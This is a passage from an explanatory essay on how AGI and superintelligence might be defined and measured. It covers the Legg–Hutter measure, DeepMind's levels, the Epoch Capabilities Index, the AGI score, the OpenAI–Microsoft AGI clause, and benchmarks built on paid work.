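A large enough lead doesn't solve the problem either. With the made-up skill scores for Bostrom's definition, a system that beat a person at everything came out ahead whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in every computable environment, because wherever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's. The proof relies on including every computable environment, however contrived. One system could win at everything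 on a shorter list of realistic tasks, but someone would have to choose those tasks.

### Why equal weights don't help

Ranking learners depends on giving environments unequal weights. Equal weights might seem fairer and would remove the need for a reference machine, but they are impossible with infinitely many environments. With a finite number, they lead to the "no free lunch" theorems that Chollet used against the idea of general intelligence. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of the sky. If every possible sequence of sky colours is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies are no evidence about tomorrow, so every method of prediction performs equally well.

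Legg and Hutter reply to the theorem by pointing out that their weights are unequal. They are right, but unequal weights aren't always enough. Lattimore and Hutter note that some unequal weightings are so symmetrical that every method still ties. They prove that a weighting based on simplicity lets some methods beat chance, but they call this result extremely weak because the guaranteed advantage may be tiny.

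The remaining dispute is over whether the measure should give more weight to simpler environments. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple patterns is enough for learning wherever the data are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The success of science is a good reason to expect fairly simple patterns in the world, but it doesn't settle which programming language to measure simplicity in, and the ranking of agents can depend on that choice.

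### No human level, and no threshold for "super"

The formula answers two of the five questions precisely. The tasks are all computable environments with limited total reward, and the weights are 2^(−K) once someone has chosen a reference machine. But the formula doesn't specify a comparison group or a margin. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the only notable one is AIXI's, the highest possible. Defining superintelligence as matching that score would exclude every machine, because none could reach it.

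Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would fall on their measure. They expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Researchers could estimate a human score by experiment, but they would still have to decide which humans to test and how far above them a superintelligence should be. Requiring twice the human score, for example, might be impossible, because nothing could reach it if people scored more than half as high as AIXI. Later scales that grade AI against people avoid the problem of placing humans on the scale by starting from human performance.

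### From a definition to a test

Legg and Hutter meant the formula as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test, and they defend the distinction by comparing intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians can precisely define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Statisticians instead check for many common patterns and accept that they might miss one. Similarly, a test could estimate Υ from a sample of environments.

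Legg and Veness built a test that approximates the Legg–Hutter measure. It generates environments by choosing random bits to form programs in a version of BF, a tiny programming language whose standard form has only eight symbols. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so simple environments appear more often and the test doesn't need to weight them separately. The test discards any environment that needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round. One bit in each program determines whether to reverse all the rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Legg and Veness used the test to compare several artificial agents, but they accept that the results depend on the choice of BF.

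José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more ambitious test in 2010, intended for machines, people and other animals. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) explains that the test adapts to the subject and is "anytime", meaning that the examiner can stop it at any moment but gets a more accurate result by waiting longer. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) used a prototype to compare AI algorithms with people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* concluded that the prototype could be applied to any kind of subject but "does not measure intelligence properly". The failure of this prototype doesn't rule out a better one.

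### Applying the idea to language models

Two tests published in 2026 apply the mathematics behind Υ to LLMs, though neither calculates Υ itself. Both use sequences of symbols, so the model never has to act in an environment.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) presents its test as a way to check claims of AGI and superintelligence. In one part, the researchers gave LLMs sequences of numbers and asked for a formula or program to generate them. For more complex sequences, the models gave longer answers and often just repeated the sequence. Newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones. The researchers conclude that further progress requires combining LLMs with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules. Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since the models that did relatively well in this part included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates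 from 2024.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) also objects that SuperARC doesn't check whether each sequence has only one reasonable continuation. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if each letter appears one more time than the last, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice. His own test, C-test ONE, excludes a sequence if another pattern of similar complexity gives a different answer.

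C-test ONE deals with the choice of reference machine by using a small LLM. Programs are then hints in ordinary English, and a hint is short if the LLM gives it a high probability. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a simple pattern, although a traditional reference machine would need a long program to list them. The test also replaces K with a measure proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length and, unlike K, can be computed. Suppose the reference LLM, after seeing the start of a sequence, gives the best hint a probability of 1 in 1,024. The hint's length is then 10 bits. If the LLM processes 4,096 tokens (fragments of text) to work out the continuation, that adds 12 bits, and the difficulty is 22. In practice, the search for hints isn't exhaustive, so the difficulty is an estimate that a better hint could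 lower.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve LLMs, which had to supply the next five terms of each sequence. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 sequences passed all the checks. Models succeeded less often on harder sequences (rank correlation −0.79). Their scores agreed fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks.

He repeated the analysis with other reference machines, including Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The results show the problem with Υ on a small scale. The table gives the estimated difficulty, in bits, at which a model's success rate falls to one in three.

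| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 178 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 162 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 125 |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes first in both columns, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite change places. The swap may be partly due to chance, because only 38 sequences passed the checks with Phi-4, and some differed from those in the other column. Still, changing the reference machine reversed the order only of two models with similar scores, which is roughly what Legg and Hutter had hoped for from natural machines.

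The hardest sequence in the Qwen3-14B version has a difficulty of 380 bits, far beyond the point where GPT-5.6 Sol usually fails. Hernández-Orallo calls the range above the tested model's limits the "supra-intelligence window", because it leaves room to measure models much stronger than today's. No people took the test, so nobody knows how many bits a human could manage.

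## Two scales that grade AI against people: DeepMind's levels and the AGI score

Two well-known scales are defined by human performance, so it is clear from the start where people fall on them. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI ranks systems by how many people they outperform. The AGI score, from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors, is a percentage on which 100 means matching a well-educated adult.

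### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced the levels in *Position* after comparing nine earlier definitions of AGI. The levels rate systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work, and exclude physical tasks. A system can reach a level before anyone deploys it. The levels are set out in a grid, with one column for systems that do a clearly defined kind of task and another for systems that do a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills.

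| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | | Calculator software | Crowdwork sites, where people do the tasks |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
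| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 up, the comparison group is adults who have the skill being tested. A system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids a problem in Bostrom's definition, under which a system could greatly exceed the average adult at Latin simply because the average adult knows none. But the rarer a skill is, the more select the group becomes, so "competent" is a much higher standard in algebraic geometry than in essay writing.

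A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple programming, but only emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. This made the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that such models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable, and suggested that level 2 best matches what most people mean by AGI.

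That rating is now out of date. Mathematics counted as a weakness in 2023, but by August 2026 an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems. Nobody can simply look up the new rating, because Morris and colleagues didn't supply a list of tasks. They also declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

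Because the required share of tasks is missing, the level of a system with uneven abilities is unclear. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 70 of 100 tasks, falls between the 50th and the 90th on another 20, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 10. It is an Expert AGI if it has to reach a level on more than half the tasks, a Competent AGI if the requirement is 90 per cent, and an Emerging AGI, in the same class as the original ChatGPT, if the requirement is 95 per cent.

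At the top of the grid, superintelligence means outperforming everyone at a wide range of tasks. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one requires no margin, so a system that narrowly beat the best person in every field would qualify. A vastly better system would get the same grade, because percentiles of human performance don't measure how far a system exceeds the best person. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might also do things no person can, such as communicating with animals, but they don't propose a way to grade such abilities.

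Even first place is hard to establish. Suppose one person in a thousand is better than a system at some task. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain nobody better than the system about 37 per cent of the time, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. Chess has a world champion the system can play, but most skills don't, and even a match may not settle the question. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but Morris and colleagues put it at level 4 rather than level 5.

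### Ten faculties in place of a task list

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind team, which included Shane Legg, took up the question of tasks. The paper divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

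Their procedure for grading a system has three stages:

1. Test it on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside party should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, so there is no need to weight faculties such as attention and memory against each other. Results from the tasks within each faculty still have to be combined, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open.

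They also changed the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, including those without the skill being tested. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 1,000 can read Latin, and a system reads it better than only two of them. It outperforms those two and the 980 who can't read Latin, which puts it at the 98th percentile. Under the 2023 rules it would be at the 10th percentile of Latin readers, far below "competent". The two DeepMind standards can therefore give very different grades for specialist knowledge, and the newer one is easier to meet.

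In another way the standard is harder. It requires a system to be more evenly capable than most people, who would fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. Suppose each person's score in a faculty is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all ten, and a part specific to that faculty, with all eleven parts drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Any two faculties then have a correlation of 0.5, yet only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. This is because the negative of the general part must be smaller than all ten specific parts, and each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest.

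Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with imaginary systems, so the framework doesn't yet show where current models stand. Good tests exist for some faculties, but Burnell's team sees large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Huxiu reports that DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle have offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five poorly covered faculties.

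### The Epoch index: no ceiling and no human mark

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of running out of ranks, but it does so by leaving people off the scale. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from models' scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

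expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. This has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, using a method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so it can compare two models that never took the same tests.

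Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate what such a number means. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a gentle slope (α = 0.08), while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steep one (α = 0.21). The last row applies the formula to Claude Fable 5.2's index value.

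| Index value | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

At an index score of 174, ARC-AGI can hardly distinguish one model from a better one, but the index can keep rising as long as researchers add harder benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning.

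The points aren't a natural unit, however, and Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number". The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 by 24 points and GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20, but that doesn't show that the more recent improvement was larger in any sense beyond the formula.

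A score of 174 also doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 is above or below human level, because Epoch AI uses only models' scores to calculate the index. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human scores to the same framework. This is difficult because different tests are hard for people and for models.

For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing item in a pattern. People averaged 81 per cent when the patterns were pictures, but small groups of volunteers averaged only about 44 per cent when they were strings of symbols. Models generally did better with the symbols, so no single difficulty value for each test can fit both people and models.

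### Do benchmark scores reflect one ability?

An index like Epoch AI's is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a general factor lies behind all of them. This factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

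The pattern looks even stronger in language models. Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, and its main factor accounted for about half the variation. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

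Much of this agreement may simply reflect the date, because newer models are better at almost everything. Here are made-up scores for six models:

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| E | 2026 | 85 | 85 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, models that are better at mathematics are worse at writing, with a correlation of −1, but across all six models the correlation is 0.96. Someone who looked only at the combined figures would conclude that a single ability explains both scores.

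Krakauer partly avoided this by analysing each period separately. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, possibly because models had begun to specialise. But Krakauer acknowledges that the later figure comes from just four models. With so few, the main factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

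The post from Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability underlies performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve them all. The author sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker factor. Models that rank high on this factor are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and most of them are versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't automatically become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

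If the deep explanation is right, intelligence in models behaves roughly like the single quantity that Fodor said Bostrom's argument needed, and a company could aim for superintelligence in "virtually all domains" by raising that one quantity. If the contingent explanation is right, the company has to improve its models in each domain separately. It would probably do best where a computer can check the answers, and make slower progress in areas like policymaking, where people can't agree on a score.

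Neither explanation rules out a serious weakness that all models share. Factor analysis uses differences between models, so a test that every model fails contributes nothing to it. Other abilities could all rise together while the missing one stayed at zero.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that thinks at least as well as a well-educated adult, across at least as wide a range of abilities. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate, and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The abilities fall into ten domains, each worth ten points.

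| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain how the Cold War ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
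| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, so we can't tell from these scores how close a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 is to 100.

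The score answers most of the five questions. It specifies the tasks and their weights, compares AI with a well-educated adult, and requires only that AI match that person. It can't measure superintelligence because it stops at 100. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that solves open problems can't get a higher mathematics score. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to measure what one educated person can usually do. They left superhuman knowledge and economic value to other measures, such as tests on paid work.

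The AGI score weights its ten domains equally to reward breadth. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. Equal weighting also makes speed count as much as reasoning, which seems odd for a system that can answer in seconds but may be wrong.

The test is less exact than its total suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but anyone can assess a system by hand with the best materials available at the time. They gave GPT-5 no points for adapting to hidden rules, an ability they illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The examiner changes the rule for matching cards without saying so, and the test-taker has to notice from the feedback. When Haznitrama and colleagues ran their own version on ten models, including GPT-5, the models did better on it than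 on any of the study's other tests, and several reached the human range. Whether models appear to have an ability can therefore depend on the details of the test.

### A jagged profile

Hendrycks and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5's scores jagged. A jagged profile is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. Haznitrama and colleagues found some surprising low points when they gave models and eleven people a game in which tokens are hidden in boxes. The player opens boxes one at a time, trying not to reopen any that can't contain a token. People scored 0.90 on average from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes as pictures. GPT-5's score on the picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description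 that contained no new information.

People had trouble remembering where they had looked, while the models had trouble using a record that was in front of them. Eleven people is a very small sample, but the difference in the kind of mistake is striking. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) links such weaknesses to missing abilities, including metacognition and the ability to update one's knowledge. It also argues that these gaps make our intuitions unreliable, because we expect an AI that does one task well to do whatever else a person with that skill could do. Competent people can also notice a weakness and make up for it, as when a student works harder after a bad midterm mark.

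Jaggedness also means a model can improve a lot without getting closer to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, if all its gains come in domains where it already has full marks.

### Why long-term memory storage scored zero

Long-term memory storage is tested with ordinary tasks, such as recalling a grocery list or the name of someone the system met the day before. GPT-5 could answer a question about the French Revolution but got no points on these tasks, because its weights stay fixed after training. It holds what it learns during a conversation only in its context, the text it is currently processing, and loses it when the conversation ends.

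The obvious solution is continual learning, in which a system keeps gaining lasting knowledge and skill after training. A developer could adjust the model's weights after every conversation, but the adjustments that store a new fact also disturb the weights that store old ones. Researchers call the resulting loss of old knowledge catastrophic forgetting. A model with millions of users would also need to learn from one person's conversations without revealing them to another, and its developer would have to keep checking that the changes hadn't made it unsafe.

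Programmers can get around the problem with a harness that saves notes and puts the relevant ones back into the context later. This is enough to recall a grocery list, but whether it counts as memory depends on what the examiner is testing. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use it as a whole and developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept that if a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the test mainly measures its ability to search, not its memory. They therefore recommend giving people the same tools, but a person with a notebook would also do much better at remembering grocery lists.

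Notes work better for facts than for skills. Someone learning the violin could write down everything the teacher said and still play badly, because most of the skill comes from practice. Similarly, an agent can note that a customer prefers short replies, but it can't easily write down the judgement a colleague develops over a year of dealing with difficult customers.

Better harnesses had improved results by 2026. Huxiu reports that one harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 by preserving the model's reasoning from one request to the next. This carries information forward without changing the model's weights. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that many current systems still learned only during training or from their context, and that a robust system should be able to keep learning and retain what it learned. A 2026 system with good notes might well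 earn some of the ten points that GPT-5 missed, but it would still lack much of what people mean by learning on the job.

### Averages hide a missing ability

Suppose a system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its AGI score is 90 per cent, which sounds close to human level, even if the missing ability is long-term memory and the system can't learn anything new. The geometric mean of the ten scores is zero, because it is the tenth root of their product and one of them is zero.

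The choice between these averages matters for AI because its scores are so uneven. For most people, it would hardly matter. Someone who scored 60 per cent in five domains and 80 per cent in the other five would have an ordinary average of 70 and a geometric mean of about 69.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses too easily. Human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

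M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and a lower *p* penalises weaknesses more heavily. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. Applied to the earlier version of the AGI scores, it gives these percentages:

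| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth, which gives a mean of 16 per cent. The choice of floor affects the results a lot, although he says one millionth is too small to do so. With the published domain scores, which add up to 57, a floor of one millionth gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent, a floor of one billionth gives 8 per cent, and a floor of 1 per cent gives 39 per cent. Raising the floor to 1 per cent would also lift GPT-5's final score from about 24 per cent to about 36 per cent. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell a score of one millionth from a score of one billionth, so the final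 score of 24 per cent depends on the choice of floor as well as on GPT-5's abilities.

Fourati supports the lower score by comparing it with other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and both results are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the percentage depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and GPT-5 might have scored 58 on an easier set.

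His more convincing point is that fixing a weakness can matter more than adding to a strength. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54. But the geometric mean could then depend almost entirely on whether the examiner accepts saved notes as memory.

The geometric mean can be too harsh as well. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but still reason and talk normally, and few would say they have no general intelligence. But they would struggle in most jobs, because most jobs involve remembering what happened yesterday. An employer who wants a system to take over a whole job needs to know its lowest score among the abilities the job requires, while one who wants to hand over only certain tasks needs the separate scores and has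 no use for either average.

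## OpenAI's economic definition and tests on paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a weakness such as poor long-term memory matters only if it stops the system from doing that work.

### The five questions again

OpenAI's definition covers all economically valuable work, including physical jobs such as nursing and roofing. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI in the workplace, uses a narrower standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He counts only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and finds that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. He accepts that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. A model that outperformed every expert on those computer tasks could therefore meet his standard but not OpenAI's.

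The definition compares AI systems with "humans", which could mean typical workers or the best in each profession. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and has no required margin. The charter includes no test. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to correct everything it produces, but it is unclear how much supervision is too much.

"Most" needs weights, and different weights can give different answers. Here is an invented economy in which AI is better at the first two kinds of work and people are better at the others:

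| Kind of work | Kinds of task | Hours a week (millions) | Hourly wage | Weekly wages (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and finance | 30 | 25 | $80 | $2,000 |
| Clerical work | 30 | 15 | $20 | $300 |
| Care, building and cleaning | 25 | 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Management and negotiation | 15 | 10 | $70 | $700 |
| **AI's share** | **60%** | **40%** | | **57.5%** |

AI is better at most of the work if we count tasks or wages, but not if we count hours.

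The answer also changes once companies start using the AI. Suppose it takes over the work in the first two rows, and competition cuts the price of that work from $2,300 million a week to $200 million. People still earn $1,700 million for the rest, so AI now accounts for only about 11 per cent of spending on work, although it is as capable as before. Fixing the list of work and its prices at a certain date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation, would avoid this, but the list would go out of date. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines have since taken over most of that work, but nobody calls those machines AGI.

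Benchmark designers face the same choice of weights. OpenAI's GDPval includes tasks such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment and compiling a report on an insurance claim for a firm of private investigators, according to Epoch AI's comparison of tests based on economic value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, a catalogue of American occupations, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks already can't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can do *most* economically valuable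 work.

### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. According to Huxiu, OpenAI insisted on a clause ending Microsoft's rights to any later technology once OpenAI's board declared it had reached AGI. The clause was meant to stop one company from owning such an important technology, but the contract never clearly defined AGI.

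The companies later added a financial threshold, which Huxiu dates to Microsoft's 2023 investment. The programmer Simon Willison has put together a history of the clause. Willison quotes a news report, based on documents that OpenAI gave its investors, that tied AGI to the profits owed to investors including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. (Keep the Future Human describes the threshold as $100 billion in *revenue*, which a company could reach while losing money.)

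A profit threshold is much easier to apply than the charter's definition, because accountants can measure profit, but it doesn't test whether a system outperforms people at most work. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, and a system that outperformed people at every job might earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones. The threshold also reportedly concerned what OpenAI's systems were *capable* of earning, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether it had been met before the money came in.

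In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would last until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until AGI. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But the companies didn't supply a definition of AGI. As TechRadar pointed out, they simply stated in their joint announcement that a panel would verify the declaration. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits under the agreement. These were easier to enforce because they were based on computing power, which engineers can measure.

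The AGI clause ended in April 2026. Huxiu reports that the companies replaced it with fixed dates, so Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and the revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman that September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement. OpenAI had also published new principles in April, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on AGI than the charter.

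The two companies had a strong interest in a clear definition. They tried a board's judgement, a sum of money and a panel of experts, and eventually used fixed dates instead. This suggests that AGI was hard to define in a contract, but it doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable, because companies change contracts for many reasons.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct tests of whether AI can do paid work. The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it from complete projects that clients posted on freelance platforms. An AI agent receives the client's brief, and human graders compare its work with what a professional freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

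The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By the middle of 2026 the best score was still below 5 per cent, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3 per cent for that model and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A gradual gain in ability can produce such a jump, because a project counts as complete only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and an agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. An agent that meets 85 per cent of requirements completes about 4 per cent of projects, since 0.85^20 is about 0.04. At 96 per cent it completes 44 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish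 automation that surges abruptly over a small set of tasks from automation that advances gradually across many. Gradual automation can look abrupt on an all-or-nothing test. They are investigating which pattern is occurring by having workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 labour-market tasks.

The index covers only work that a client can describe in a brief and receive as a finished product. It therefore leaves out physical work and much of what employees do, such as looking after a customer for years or settling an argument between two departments. Even for freelance work, a score of 41.3 per cent is short of the "most" in OpenAI's definition, which also requires a system to outperform people rather than match them.

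### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would also apply to a colleague's work.

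Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. These may have been the easier requirements, so the models weren't necessarily 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models met the contractor standard on a task analysing a data centre. Whether AI "outperforms humans" at that task may therefore depend on whether an employer would otherwise hire a contractor or an employee.

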